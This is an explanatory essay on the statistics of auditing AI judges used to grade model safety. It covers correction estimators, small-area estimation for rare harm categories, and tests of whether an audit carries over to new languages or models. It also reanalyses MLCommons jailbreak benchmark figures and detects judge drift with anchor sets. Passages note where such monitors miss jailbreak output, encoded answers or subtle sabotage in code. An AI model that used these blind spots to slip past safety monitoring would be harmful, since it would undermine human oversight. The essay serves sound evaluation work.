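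These judges are old, but the theorem depends on how good a judge is relative to the model it grades, so it still applies to better judges if the models improve as fast. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. That may be true when a judge looks for a bomb recipe in a reply, but it is less likely when a judge looks for subtle sabotage in a long piece of code.

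### When human labels alone did better

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to correct a judge or to estimate the rate directly. They used votes on comparisons involving the early model Alpaca-13B from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone of how often people preferred GPT-4's answers.

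The result partly reflects their decision to test the Rogan–Gladen correction rather than the difference estimator. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% of each to give a lower variance than the labels alone, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. At that rate, with 80% of each, Rogan–Gladen has 78% more variance than the labels alone. With the same judge and labels, the plain difference estimator would have 20% less variance than the labels alone, and the tuned one 36% less.

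But better formulas don't make up for a weak judge. Chen and colleagues also tested two judges on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of newer models. The judges' sensitivity and specificity imply that tuning would save about 2% to 22% of the labels. With about 41 to 49 labels for each pair, the tuned 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Applying the usual formula to the same labels without any judge gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, so these judges seem to have added nothing. This may be because each vote is one user's preference, which even a very good judge can't predict reliably.

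A correction can also make results worse when the judge is already accurate and the audit is small. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by GPT-4.1's raw verdicts and recovered the exact human ranking in 86% of random splits of the data. When they corrected the verdicts with a tenth of the human labels, this fell to 46%. With 40% of the labels, the corrected verdicts recovered the ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. But without an audit, a team can't tell whether its judge is accurate enough to leave uncorrected.

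### Why not use people alone?

A team that has to label a random sample anyway may not need a judge to estimate a single overall rate. The 400 labels in the example already give an unbiased estimate of 9%, and the judge only makes it more precise. Whether that precision is worth adding depends on cost. The tuned estimator improves precision as much as labelling about 496 more outputs, which would take one person about 41 hours at five minutes each. That labour would probably cost more than running a judge that already exists. But a judge with a ρ² of 0.02 would save only about eight of the 400 labels, which is too few to justify building one.

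The judge is more useful if the team uses its verdicts to choose which outputs to label. Suppose the team draws 200 flagged and 200 passed outputs at random, then weights each group by its share of the target. If the harmful shares are as in the table, the margin falls to about 1.5 points, the same as from roughly 1,380 labels without a judge. The 1,380 figure is approximate because the team would expect only two or three misses among the 200 passed outputs. The gain exceeds Dorner and colleagues' ceiling for this judge because the ceiling assumes that every output is equally likely to be selected. In their tests of frontier models, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

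### What the random draw covers

The team estimated the correction of −3 points for the 100,000 outputs from which it drew its audit. If the judge flags 15% of a new model's outputs, subtracting 3 points gives a valid estimate of 12% only if the average residual is the same for both models, which is again a transport assumption. Applying the correction to next month's outputs from the old model requires a similar assumption, since users and attacks change. The team also has to audit the version of the judge that graded the outputs. If the developer updated the judge after it had graded half the outputs, residuals from the new version don't measure the old version's errors on that half.

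The correction doesn't change any individual verdict either. About a third of the 12,000 flagged outputs are harmless, and about 1% of the 88,000 passed ones are harmful, but the 9% estimate doesn't show which ones. A team that wants to suspend users for harmful requests still has to read the transcripts.

The rates for subgroups can be wrong even when the overall rate is accurate. The 16 false alarms might all be in one language and the 4 misses in another. If the judge flagged 2% of the outputs in some language, subtracting the overall correction of 3 points would give a rate of −1%. The team could use only the labels from that language, but if the language made up 5% of the outputs, the audit would contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error would be around ten points.

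## Estimating error for groups with few or no labels

An audit large enough to estimate an overall rate can still contain very few labels for each subgroup. For example, a random audit of 400 outputs will include only about four from a harm category that makes up 1% of the total. Judges' errors often differ by language, subject and attack, so these subgroups may need their own error rates. Survey statisticians call such a subgroup a domain, or a "small area" because many of their examples are counties and towns. Small-area estimation combines a domain's few observations with information from other domains.

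A simpler policy is to publish nothing about small groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) explains that the US national school assessment reports a group's average score only if the sample includes at least 62 students from that group. In some years, this rule left more than 40 states without a published average for American Indian and Alaska Native students. A similar rule for judges would leave out rare harms and less common languages.

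### Three estimates for one domain

A direct estimate uses only the group's own labels. If auditors chose the cases at random, it is right on average but imprecise when there are few labels. A synthetic estimate applies the overall pattern to the group. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the group has the same error rate as everything else. This estimate is much more precise, but it is wrong if the group is unusual. A composite estimate is a weighted average of the two.

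Suppose a judge errs on 10% of cases overall and on 3 of the 10 labelled cases in one harm category. The direct estimate for that category is 30%, and the synthetic estimate is 10%. Three errors in ten is weak evidence that the category is unusual. If 20 categories all had a true error rate of 10% and people labelled ten cases in each, the chance of finding three or more errors in at least one category would be 77%.

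In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a way to choose the weight, which they used to estimate incomes in small places. Their model has two parts:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = synthetic estimate + domain effect

The domain effect is the amount by which a domain departs from the overall pattern. The model assumes that these effects are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The best compromise is then

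composite estimate = weight × direct estimate + (1 − weight) × synthetic estimate,

where

weight = between-domain variance / (between-domain variance + sampling variance).

The sampling variance for 3 errors in 10 is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10, or 0.021. If true error rates differ between domains with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the between-domain variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. The weight is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.021), or 0.11, and the composite estimate is about 12%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the weight is 0.52 and the estimate is about 20%.

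| Errors among the category's labels | Direct estimate | Composite if domains differ by 5 points | Composite if domains differ by 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 17% | 27% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% | 29% |

The Fay–Herriot model is still among the most widely used of its kind, according to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026). Statisticians also apply it to yes-or-no outcomes, even though it assumes that direct estimates are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for ten labels. If the judge makes no errors on a category's ten cases, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero. The direct estimate then gets a weight of 1 and the composite estimate is 0%, even though ten cases without errors don't establish that the error rate is zero.

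One remedy is to calculate the sampling variance from the overall error rate, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009. If domains differ by 5 points, the category with no errors then gets an estimate of about 8%, and the category with three errors gets 14% instead of 12%.

Another remedy is to model the counts themselves. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for counts of correct answers, and its estimates for subdomains with few observations also use data from others in the same domain. In the example, the calculation amounts to adding 35 imaginary cases with 3.5 errors to the ten real ones. The category with three errors then has 6.5 errors in 45 cases, which is again an error rate of 14%.

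A unit-level model uses individual cases instead of domain averages. Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced the best-known one in 1988 to estimate how much land in Iowa's counties was planted with corn and soybeans. They combined farmers' reports, which covered only some of the land, with satellite data. An audit would use the judge's scores in place of the satellite data and human labels in place of the farmers' reports. An analyst would fit one relation between scores and labels across all domains, add an effect for each domain, then average the predictions over all the cases in each domain.

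### How much do domains differ?

The weight depends on how much the true error rates differ between domains, which nobody observes directly. Analysts estimate it by taking the variance of the observed error rates and subtracting the part that sampling alone would produce, as psychologists did with validation studies of employment tests.

Suppose 20 categories have ten labels each, and their observed error rates have a standard deviation of 10.7 points, or a variance of 0.0115. Sampling accounts for about 0.009 of that. The remaining 0.0025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 points.

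This estimate is very uncertain. With 20 categories, the standard error of the observed variance is about 0.0037, which is larger than the 0.0025 left after the subtraction. The true standard deviation between categories could plausibly be anywhere from zero to ten percentage points. If it is zero, every category should get an estimate of 10%, regardless of its own labels. If it is ten points, the category with three errors should get about 20%. Labelling 40 cases in each category instead of 10 would reduce the standard error to about 0.0015. A team that can't label that many should report its estimates under several assumptions about how much categories differ.

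### The exceptional domain

Pooling information across domains can reduce the average error while making the estimate for an unusual domain worse. Suppose the judge's true error rate is 9% in 19 categories and 30% in the twentieth, and people label ten random cases in each. The overall rate is about 10%, and the standard deviation between categories is 4.6 points. The table compares the typical error (root mean squared error) of direct estimates with that of Fay–Herriot estimates that use the correct overall rate and standard deviation.

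| | Direct | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error across all 20 categories | 9.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Typical error in the 19 ordinary categories | 9.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical error in the exceptional category | 14.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Average estimate for the exceptional category | 30% | 14% |
| Chance that this estimate is above 20% | 62% | 1% |

Pooling more than halves the typical error, but it almost guarantees that nobody will notice the one category that differs from the other 19. If that category is help with biological weapons, better estimates for the others don't make up for missing it.

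On average, the direct estimates would also wrongly show an error rate above 20% in about one of the 19 ordinary categories, but investigating a false alarm takes little work. A team could publish the composite estimates and use the direct ones to decide where to label more cases. With 100 labels in the exceptional category, its composite estimate would average 24%.

Confidence intervals can also have good average coverage while failing in one exceptional category. If a method's intervals always contained the true rate in the 19 ordinary categories and never in the twentieth, their average coverage would still be 95%.

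In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested composite estimates on language-model benchmarks divided into subgroups such as topics. Their synthetic estimates came from a regression on features such as the model's confidence in its answers. On average, the composite estimate had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimate and 20% lower than the synthetic one. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and most had coverage of at least 90%.

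That coverage is an average over subgroups and isn't guaranteed for any one of them. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who overlook this could draw unsupported conclusions about a single subgroup. They add that anyone who cares about only some of the subgroups shouldn't minimise the average error over all of them. Pooling also didn't always reduce the average error. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a benchmark with mostly large subgroups, the composite estimate's mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the direct estimate.

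Intervals can also be far too narrow on average. Yavuz and Kaplan simulated school test scores for small racial and ethnic groups in ten US states that differed from the national pattern. A standard model of the Battese, Harter and Fuller type was off by an average of 7.5 points on a 500-point scale, and its 95% intervals contained the true average only 50% of the time. In ten more typical states, the intervals contained it 72% of the time.

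They also tested a model that lets each feature, such as a student's race, have a different effect in each state, and borrows less where those effects vary more. Its intervals had 93% coverage in both sets of states. But its average error in the unusual states was 10.7 points, higher than that of the other model, whose intervals were much less trustworthy.

### Better predictions for each domain

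An exceptional domain is easier to detect if a measurable feature predicts its error rate. Suppose the judge makes more errors in categories with long transcripts, and a regression on transcript length predicts a 20% error rate for the category with three errors in ten. The synthetic estimate is then 20%. If categories differ from the regression's predictions by 5 points, the composite estimate is about 21%, compared with 12% when the synthetic estimate was the overall rate.

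Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found that such predictions accounted for most of the gain from pooling. They corrected each domain's estimate with random labels from that domain, using the tuned difference estimator from the previous section, and then smoothed the corrected estimates with a Fay–Herriot model.

In one test, researchers estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 labels for each. With the labels alone, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points, and pulling the estimates toward a common average barely reduced it. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. Using this measure both to correct the estimates and to predict each task type's average reduced the error to 6.1 points. Basing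 each estimate more on other task types in the same benchmark reduced it to 5.9.

The other test used people's ratings of chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The domains were 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, with about 108 labels each. GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, predicted the ratings. Its scores correlated at only 0.40 with ratings of individual responses, but at 0.93 with the domains' average ratings, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. The best method combined the judge's scores with features such as response length and reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of domains where direct estimates were least precise, the 95% intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7.

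A judge's accuracy on individual cases doesn't show how well it predicts domain averages. In the phi-4 test, Kawano and colleagues also used the answers of two earlier models as predictors. Both predicted phi-4's results on individual questions about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but one was much better at predicting which types of task phi-4 would do badly on. The other, a mathematics specialist, did well on mathematics and poorly at following instructions, so its domain averages were a misleading guide to phi-4's.

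Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use the automated predictions as the synthetic estimate. They estimated the average star rating of 200 Amazon products, with human ratings for a fifth of the reviews and predictions from BERT, an early language model, for the rest. Their method first applies the tuned difference estimator to each product, then pulls the result toward BERT's average prediction for that product, more strongly when the estimate is less precise. A single number sets the overall strength of the pull and is chosen to minimise the estimated total error.

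With a version of BERT trained on other products' reviews, the mean squared error was 86% lower than with the human ratings alone. With an untrained version it was 65% lower, and in a similar test on 122 groups of galaxy images it was 57% lower. Depending on the test, 67% to 81% of the estimates for individual products or galaxy groups were closer to the truth than the estimates from labels alone. The tuned estimator without shrinkage improved a similar share, 68% to 76%, so shrinkage isn't the main reason that some estimates didn't improve.

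More seriously, the guarantee covers only the total error over many problems. If the predictions are good for 199 products and badly wrong for one, the shared setting will pull estimates strongly toward the predictions, which moves that product's estimate in the wrong direction. Li and Ignatiadis leave confidence intervals to future work, and the kind they propose would also guarantee coverage only on average.

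### Borrowing how to read the judge's scores

An analyst can also use other domains to interpret the judge's scores in one domain without pulling its estimate toward the other domains' estimates. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) call each domain a task and handle it in three steps.

1. Using the labels from all the other tasks, fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected human ratings.
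2. Apply the curve to every judge score in the task of interest.
3. Average the converted scores and add the average residual from that task's own random labels.

If the other tasks are misleading, the curve fits badly and the residuals are large, which widens the interval. But the last step still removes the bias, so with enough labels the interval is valid for that particular task, which shrinkage does not guarantee.

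The curve helps only if it isn't a straight line. Suppose the other tasks show that the judge scores everything 0.1 too high. Subtracting 0.1 from every score also raises every residual by 0.1, so the estimate doesn't change. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either if the analyst tunes λ, the weight on the judge's scores, because tuning already rescales them. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, any gain over the tuned estimator must come from a nonlinear relation. Yes-or-no verdicts take only two values, and a straight line fits any two points, so the method can improve on the tuned estimator only if the judge gives graded scores.

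Their case study tests whether chatbots answer election questions differently depending on what users reveal about themselves. Each task compares one model's answers to two versions of the same questions, for example with and without the words "I am a Democrat". The 72 tasks covered three models, and each task had 186 pairs of answers. The researchers paid 5,760 people to rate how similar the answers were in meaning for 40 pairs per task, usually with five ratings per pair. The judge, GPT-5-mini, also scored the pairs.

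For any one task, the other 71 supplied 2,840 labelled pairs for fitting the curve, compared with 40 from the task itself. The resulting intervals were narrower than those from the ordinary difference estimator. A variant that blends the shared curve with one fitted to the task's own labels needed more labels to perform as well. It is meant for tasks that differ too much for a single curve to suit them all.

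Emmenegger and colleagues couldn't check whether the intervals contained the true averages, because people had labelled only 40 of the 186 pairs in each task. They could check this in a rehearsal that used GPT-5-mini's scores in place of human labels and GPT-4o mini as the judge. With few labels, tuning λ made the intervals too narrow, so they left it at 1 in the human study. Without tuning, simple rescaling can also make intervals narrower, so some of the gain in the human study may not have needed a bent curve.

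### Domains with no labels

If a domain has no labels, there is no direct estimate and only the synthetic one remains. Using it means extrapolating from whichever domains happen to have labels, as with a convenience audit. The advantage of small-area estimation is that it makes the assumption explicit and can attach a variance to it:

variance = between-domain variance + variance of the synthetic estimate.

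Suppose a random audit of 400 cases from the labelled domains finds an error rate of 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 7% to 13%. A team that applied this interval to a new domain would be assuming that all domains have the same error rate. If the rates vary across domains with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the new domain is about 0% to 20%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, its upper end rises to about 40%.

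Even these wider intervals assume that the new domain resembles a random draw from the same population as the labelled ones. Often it doesn't, because domains tend to lack labels for a reason, and cases that are hard for people to label may also be hard for the judge. An audit in English alone can't provide an interval for Swahili, because you can't estimate how much languages differ using data from only one. Kawano and colleagues note that their models can produce an estimate for a domain without labels if its other features are known, but they say that when to trust such an estimate is an open question.

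A few labels from the new domain help most when domains differ a lot. With 20 random labels, the margin of error would fall from about 30 points to 12 if domains differ by 15 points, but only from about 10 to 8 if they differ by 5.

### Checks that survey offices use

Survey offices often check their small-area estimates against a more reliable total, a practice called benchmarking. If the county estimates don't add up to the state figure, which comes from a much larger sample, statisticians adjust them until they do. For an AI judge, the reliable total would be the overall error rate from a random audit. If the domain estimates, weighted by size, average 8% and the audit gives 10%, the analyst can multiply each estimate by 1.25.

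Benchmarking can expose a model that is wrong in the same direction in almost every domain. But it can't show which domain is wrong, and the adjustment also changes estimates that were already right. It would have missed the exceptional category among the 20, because pulling every category toward the overall rate by the same proportion leaves their average unchanged, so the estimates would still have matched the total.

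Analysts can test their estimates for domains without labels by using a domain that has many. They hide its labels, predict its error rate from the other domains, and compare the prediction with the direct estimate from the hidden labels. A team with 400 labels in each of several languages could do this for every language in turn. If the predictions were usually within 5 percentage points of the direct estimates, the team would have some reason to trust a prediction for a similar language without labels. The test works poorly when the hidden domain has only ten labels, because its direct estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

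Kawano and colleagues developed a related check for domains that do have labels. They divide each domain's labels into five parts, make the estimates without one part, and compare them with the left-out labels. They repeat this for each part to see which method predicts best. But the left-out labels are also a small sample, so even a perfect estimate would appear to have errors. In the test with chatbot ratings, the simple version of this check made the chosen method's typical error look four times as large as it was. Correcting for the noise in the left-out labels brought the reported error to within about 7% of the true one.

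The correction works only if people chose the labelled cases at random within each domain. Kawano and colleagues also simulated an audit of the chatbot ratings in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to get a label. The estimates were biased, and labelling more responses in the same way didn't reduce the bias. Holding out some of the labels wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the held-out labels would have had the same bias.

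## Testing whether an audit transfers

Suppose a team has audited a judge on English transcripts and wants to use the results for Swahili ones. The team needs to know whether the judge errs in the same way in both languages. To find out, it has to label some Swahili transcripts, and with enough of those it could measure the judge's error in Swahili directly, without the English audit.

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists apply findings from one population to another. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that "extrapolation" can mean generalising from a sample to the larger population it came from, or to a different population. A random audit justifies the first kind of generalisation, but the circle arises with the second.

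### Steel's way out

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice, and nobody could ethically run the trial that would show which species humans resemble. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process from poison to tumour in humans. In general, Steel advises comparing two populations at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

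Some judges also work in stages. If a new attack makes a model encode its answers, a team can check whether the judge decoded them correctly, which takes much less expertise than deciding whether they would help someone build a weapon. If the judge decoded them incorrectly, the team could reject its verdicts on those answers. Otherwise, the team would still need to check the later stages.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method helps with most questions in economics and public policy. Populations can differ in how common a feature is, how strongly it affects the result, or whether it affects the result at all. Reweighting deals only with the first of these differences. In one of his examples, supplementary teaching helps pupils in the study population, but in the target population, other pupils stigmatise those who receive it, and the recipients'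 results get worse. Adjusting for the number of pupils who receive it would then move the prediction in the wrong direction.

Reweighting an audit by transcript length would similarly fail if long transcripts confused the judge in English but not in Swahili. To find that out, the team would have to label Swahili transcripts of different lengths, so the circle remains. Khosrowi also argues that Steel's method is better at explaining an effect that has already occurred in the target than at predicting one that hasn't. A developer who wants to know whether an audit will hold for next year's model has to predict, because that model has no outputs to compare yet.

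### How many labels a test needs

Once the outputs exist, a team can partly avoid the circularity by checking whether the judge's error has changed a lot, which takes fewer labels than measuring the error precisely.

In Fiedler's experiment on exam questions, for example, correcting Gemma's biology accuracy with error rates borrowed from Qwen gave 24.4% instead of 76.6%. Labelling 20 of Gemma's answers would have exposed the problem, because about 15 would have been right, while the correction implied about five.

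Smaller failures are much harder to detect. The usual test labels a random sample of the new cases and checks whether their average residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest average error that the test detects 80% of the time is

2.8 × spread of the residuals / √(number of labels).

The spread is the standard deviation. The 2.8 is 1.96 (from the 5% limit on false alarms) plus 0.84 (from the 80% chance of detection). The table uses a spread of 0.4, which corresponds to a yes-or-no judge that is wrong on about 16% of cases.

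| Labels from the new population | Average error detected 80% of the time | Chance of missing an average error of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 71% |
| 784 | 0.04 | 20% |

With 50 labels, the test will probably detect a failure that moves the measured rate by 16 percentage points and probably miss one that moves it by four. Detecting the smaller failure reliably takes 784 labels, which is more work than measuring the harmful share from scratch. A team could do that to within four points with about 600 labels at most, without using a judge or an earlier audit.

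The test therefore saves labels only if the team can tolerate moderate errors and mainly wants to rule out large ones. Tolerating moderate errors is often reasonable when comparing very different systems, but seldom when harm is rare, because an average error of 0.04 is four times a true harm rate of 0.01.

### Testing each new system

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turned this test into a routine. A team labels some responses from one system and uses them to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected human scores. Before using the curve on another system, the team labels about 50 to 200 of that system's responses and tests whether the average residual differs from zero. If the test detects no difference, the team reuses the curve. Otherwise, it fits a new curve or declines to report a score level for that system.

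Landesberg and Narayan tried the routine on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Five systems answered every prompt. They fitted the curve using responses from one of these, Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers.

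The other three Llama systems passed. The unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means its converted scores were far too high. Since all five systems answered the same prompts, checking for a change in them would not have revealed the problem.

Landesberg and Narayan withheld the unhelpful system's score level but still ranked it last. They give its corrected score as about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. If that were right, its uncorrected score would have been 0.79, and it would have ranked above the others before correction. The 0.48 is therefore probably the uncorrected score, which would put the true score near 0.17.

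An error of 0.31 is easy to detect, requiring only about 14 labels if the spread is 0.4. Smaller errors require more. When GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions to programming problems, its scores were too high by an average of 0.065, using automated tests as the reference. With the same spread, a team would need about 300 labels to detect that error reliably, which is more than the 50 to 200 that Landesberg and Narayan recommend. Testing several systems at once also makes errors harder to detect. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across four systems, the team needs stronger evidence for each, which raises the smallest error that 50 labels can reliably detect from 0.16 to 0.19.

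The main weakness of the Chatbot Arena experiment is that its reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment shows that the test can detect when GPT-4.1 nano stops predicting GPT-5's scores. If both models overrated the same kind of bad answer, the residuals would still average zero and the system would pass.

Landesberg and Narayan also found that reweighting old responses was a poor substitute for the test. They reweighted the first system's responses to resemble those of each new system, then adjusted the weights until the effective sample size was above 80% of the maximum. As in Afrin and Shihab's tests, the high figure was misleading. The method ordered pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the curve to new responses from each system ordered 94% of pairs correctly when the curve also accounted for response length.

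### What a passed test leaves open

A system can pass the audit because the judge's errors on it cancel out. Suppose half of a system's transcripts are long and half short. The judge misses harm in 8% of the long ones and raises false alarms on 8% of the short ones, so the average residual is zero. If 80% of next month's transcripts are long, the judge will understate the harmful share by 4.8 percentage points, even though its error rates on long and short transcripts haven't changed.

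Landesberg and Narayan call their test necessary but not sufficient for this reason. They suggest a stronger test that divides the judge's scores into ten bands and checks the average residual in each. But if a team splits 200 labels evenly, each band gets only 20, and the smallest average residual the team can reliably detect in a band is about 0.25. Correcting for running ten tests raises that to about 0.33.

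Passing with few labels is also weak evidence that the average residual is near zero. If the residuals on 50 labels average exactly zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for the average still runs from −0.11 to +0.11. Reporting this interval is more useful than reporting only that the judge passed, because readers can decide whether an error of 0.11 would matter to them. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 250 labels.

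Afrin and Shihab found a similar limit using a different method. They derived a bound for checking whether a correction carries over from one task to another, which they say "certifies failure but not success". The bound needs about 1,000 labels per task to establish even a failure, far more than they had.

The test can also detect a change in prevalence, which makes a curve inaccurate but has little effect on the Rogan–Gladen correction. In a separate experiment by Landesberg and Narayan on 9,999 pairs of answers, the first answer was better in about 51% of the target pairs. When that share was 30% or 70% in the audit, their curve was off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen correction's average error stayed below 0.007. A team that didn't know whether the shares matched could detect an error of 0.14 with about 64 labels, again assuming a spread of 0.4.

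### A rate that the audit rules out

Some failures can be detected without new labels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking whether the judge's scores for a new system fall within the range seen in the audit. The curve has no labels to support it outside that range, so if more than 5% of the new scores fall there, the team shouldn't report a level until it has labelled some of those responses.

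Another check uses the share of outputs that the judge flags. This share is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so it must lie between them, whatever the true rate of harm. If it doesn't, the audit's estimates of these two rates can't both be right for those outputs.

The figures in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) fail this check. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, both in plain form and disguised with jailbreaks. A group of language models judged the responses.

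To audit the judge, MLCommons collected human labels for 859 jailbreak responses from 12 models. Nine reviewers all labelled the same 40 responses, and one reviewer labelled each of the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if none were harmful. But in the benchmark it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks.

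For the jailbreaks, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −0.42,

or a harmful share of −42%. Since a share can't be negative, the audit's error rates can't have held in the benchmark. This follows from arithmetic on the published figures, without anyone reading a single response.

The breakdowns also fail the check. The judge flagged at most 22.66% of responses in any harm category and at most 35.7% for any type of attack. For plain requests about violent crime, it flagged 3 of 192 responses (1.56%), but at the audit's false-positive rate it should have flagged at least 73. The jailbreak figures are the fairer comparison, though, because the audit covered only responses to jailbreaks, which Maple and colleagues consider much harder to judge.

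Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if only 100 of the 859 audited responses were harmless, the usual 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 28% to 47%. The responses came from only 15 requests, so the interval could be somewhat wider, but 18.65% is far below it.

The judge's false-positive rate on the benchmark's jailbreaks was at most 18.65%, less than half its rate in the audit, unless it flagged harmful responses less often than harmless ones. A likely reason for the lower rate is that the benchmark contained more easy cases. The judge first checks for a refusal and passes clear ones, so a set with many clear refusals would produce few false alarms. This would be the reverse of the usual spectrum bias, because the cases used for validation would be harder than those in use. The choice of responses for the audit may also have affected the rate,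 since its 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models allow 1,800 combinations and people labelled fewer than 900 responses. Mistakes by reviewers working alone could also have contributed.

The true rate can't be worked out from the impossible one. If the judge still caught 83.6% of harmful responses, the harmful share under attack was between zero and 22%. If it caught fewer, the share could be higher. A possible rate doesn't show that an audit transfers either, because a judge with a false-positive rate of 2% would fail this check only if it flagged less than 2% of the outputs or a share higher than its sensitivity.

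### Whether relative grades avoid the problem

Maple and colleagues accept that the benchmark's absolute rates are imprecise, but say the judge was stable enough for relative grading. The benchmark divides each model's flagged rate by that of a reference model and grades most models on this ratio. They argue that dividing cancels part of the error all the models share. They also concede that the error may differ between models and attacks, so it "may not cancel uniformly in all comparisons".

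If the error rates were the same for every model, the judge would rank the models correctly, apart from sampling error. The grades could still be wrong, because even a uniform false-alarm rate distorts the ratios the grades are based on. Suppose the judge catches 83.6% of every model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The reference model produces harmful responses 2% of the time and another model 8% of the time. The judge flags 11.5% of the reference model's responses and 15.9% of the other's. The true ratio is 4, which is graded "Poor", but the measured ratio is 1.4, which is graded "Good".

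In the benchmark's main result, disguising the requests raised the share of flagged responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. If harmful responses were rare in both conditions, an increase of about eight points in the false-positive rate could produce the whole rise. That is possible, since jailbreaks often produce strangely formatted responses that are harder to judge. This explanation is less convincing for the three smallest models, whose flagged rates rose by an average of about 21 points.

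For the next version, MLCommons plans a new judge and a larger set of human labels, with more checking of disagreements. Maple and colleagues also say the set should cover more models, because the labels appeared to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it.

### When the judge itself changes

An audit can also go out of date because the judge has changed. Many judges are models run by another company, which can update them without notice. If a product's average score then falls, the team can't tell from the scores whether the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

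An anchor set is a fixed set of human-labelled cases that the current judge scores repeatedly. It helps to separate changes in the judge from changes in what it scores. Because the cases and their labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested anchor sets on simulated streams of 1,200 responses, with a change after the 300th. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five responses. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which shifted the average score on each scale by at most 0.07 out of 1. Re-scoring the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs with chatbot responses and in 50 of 60 with summaries. For the chatbot responses, detection typically took about 500 responses, or 100 re-scored anchors. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored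 after every 20 responses, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs for each kind of text.

In another test, the judge received stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores and made the product look worse. Li ran a second monitor to detect a decline in the product. The rule was to blame the judge if the anchors raised an alarm before that monitor did, or within 300 responses afterwards. Using this rule, Li correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot responses and in all 120 with summaries. The product had also got worse in half of those runs, but the rule doesn't check for that once the judge has been blamed.

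The rule works only if the anchors trigger an alarm quickly enough. When Li used the smaller anchor set, a shorter waiting period and a larger, artificial change in the judge, the product monitor usually triggered first, and the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

### Checking too often

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. According to Li, the usual practice is to run a z-test on the gap between the judge and the human labels after every new observation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. On streams in which nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with chatbot responses and 67% of runs with summaries. If the tests were independent, 27 of them would be enough to give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

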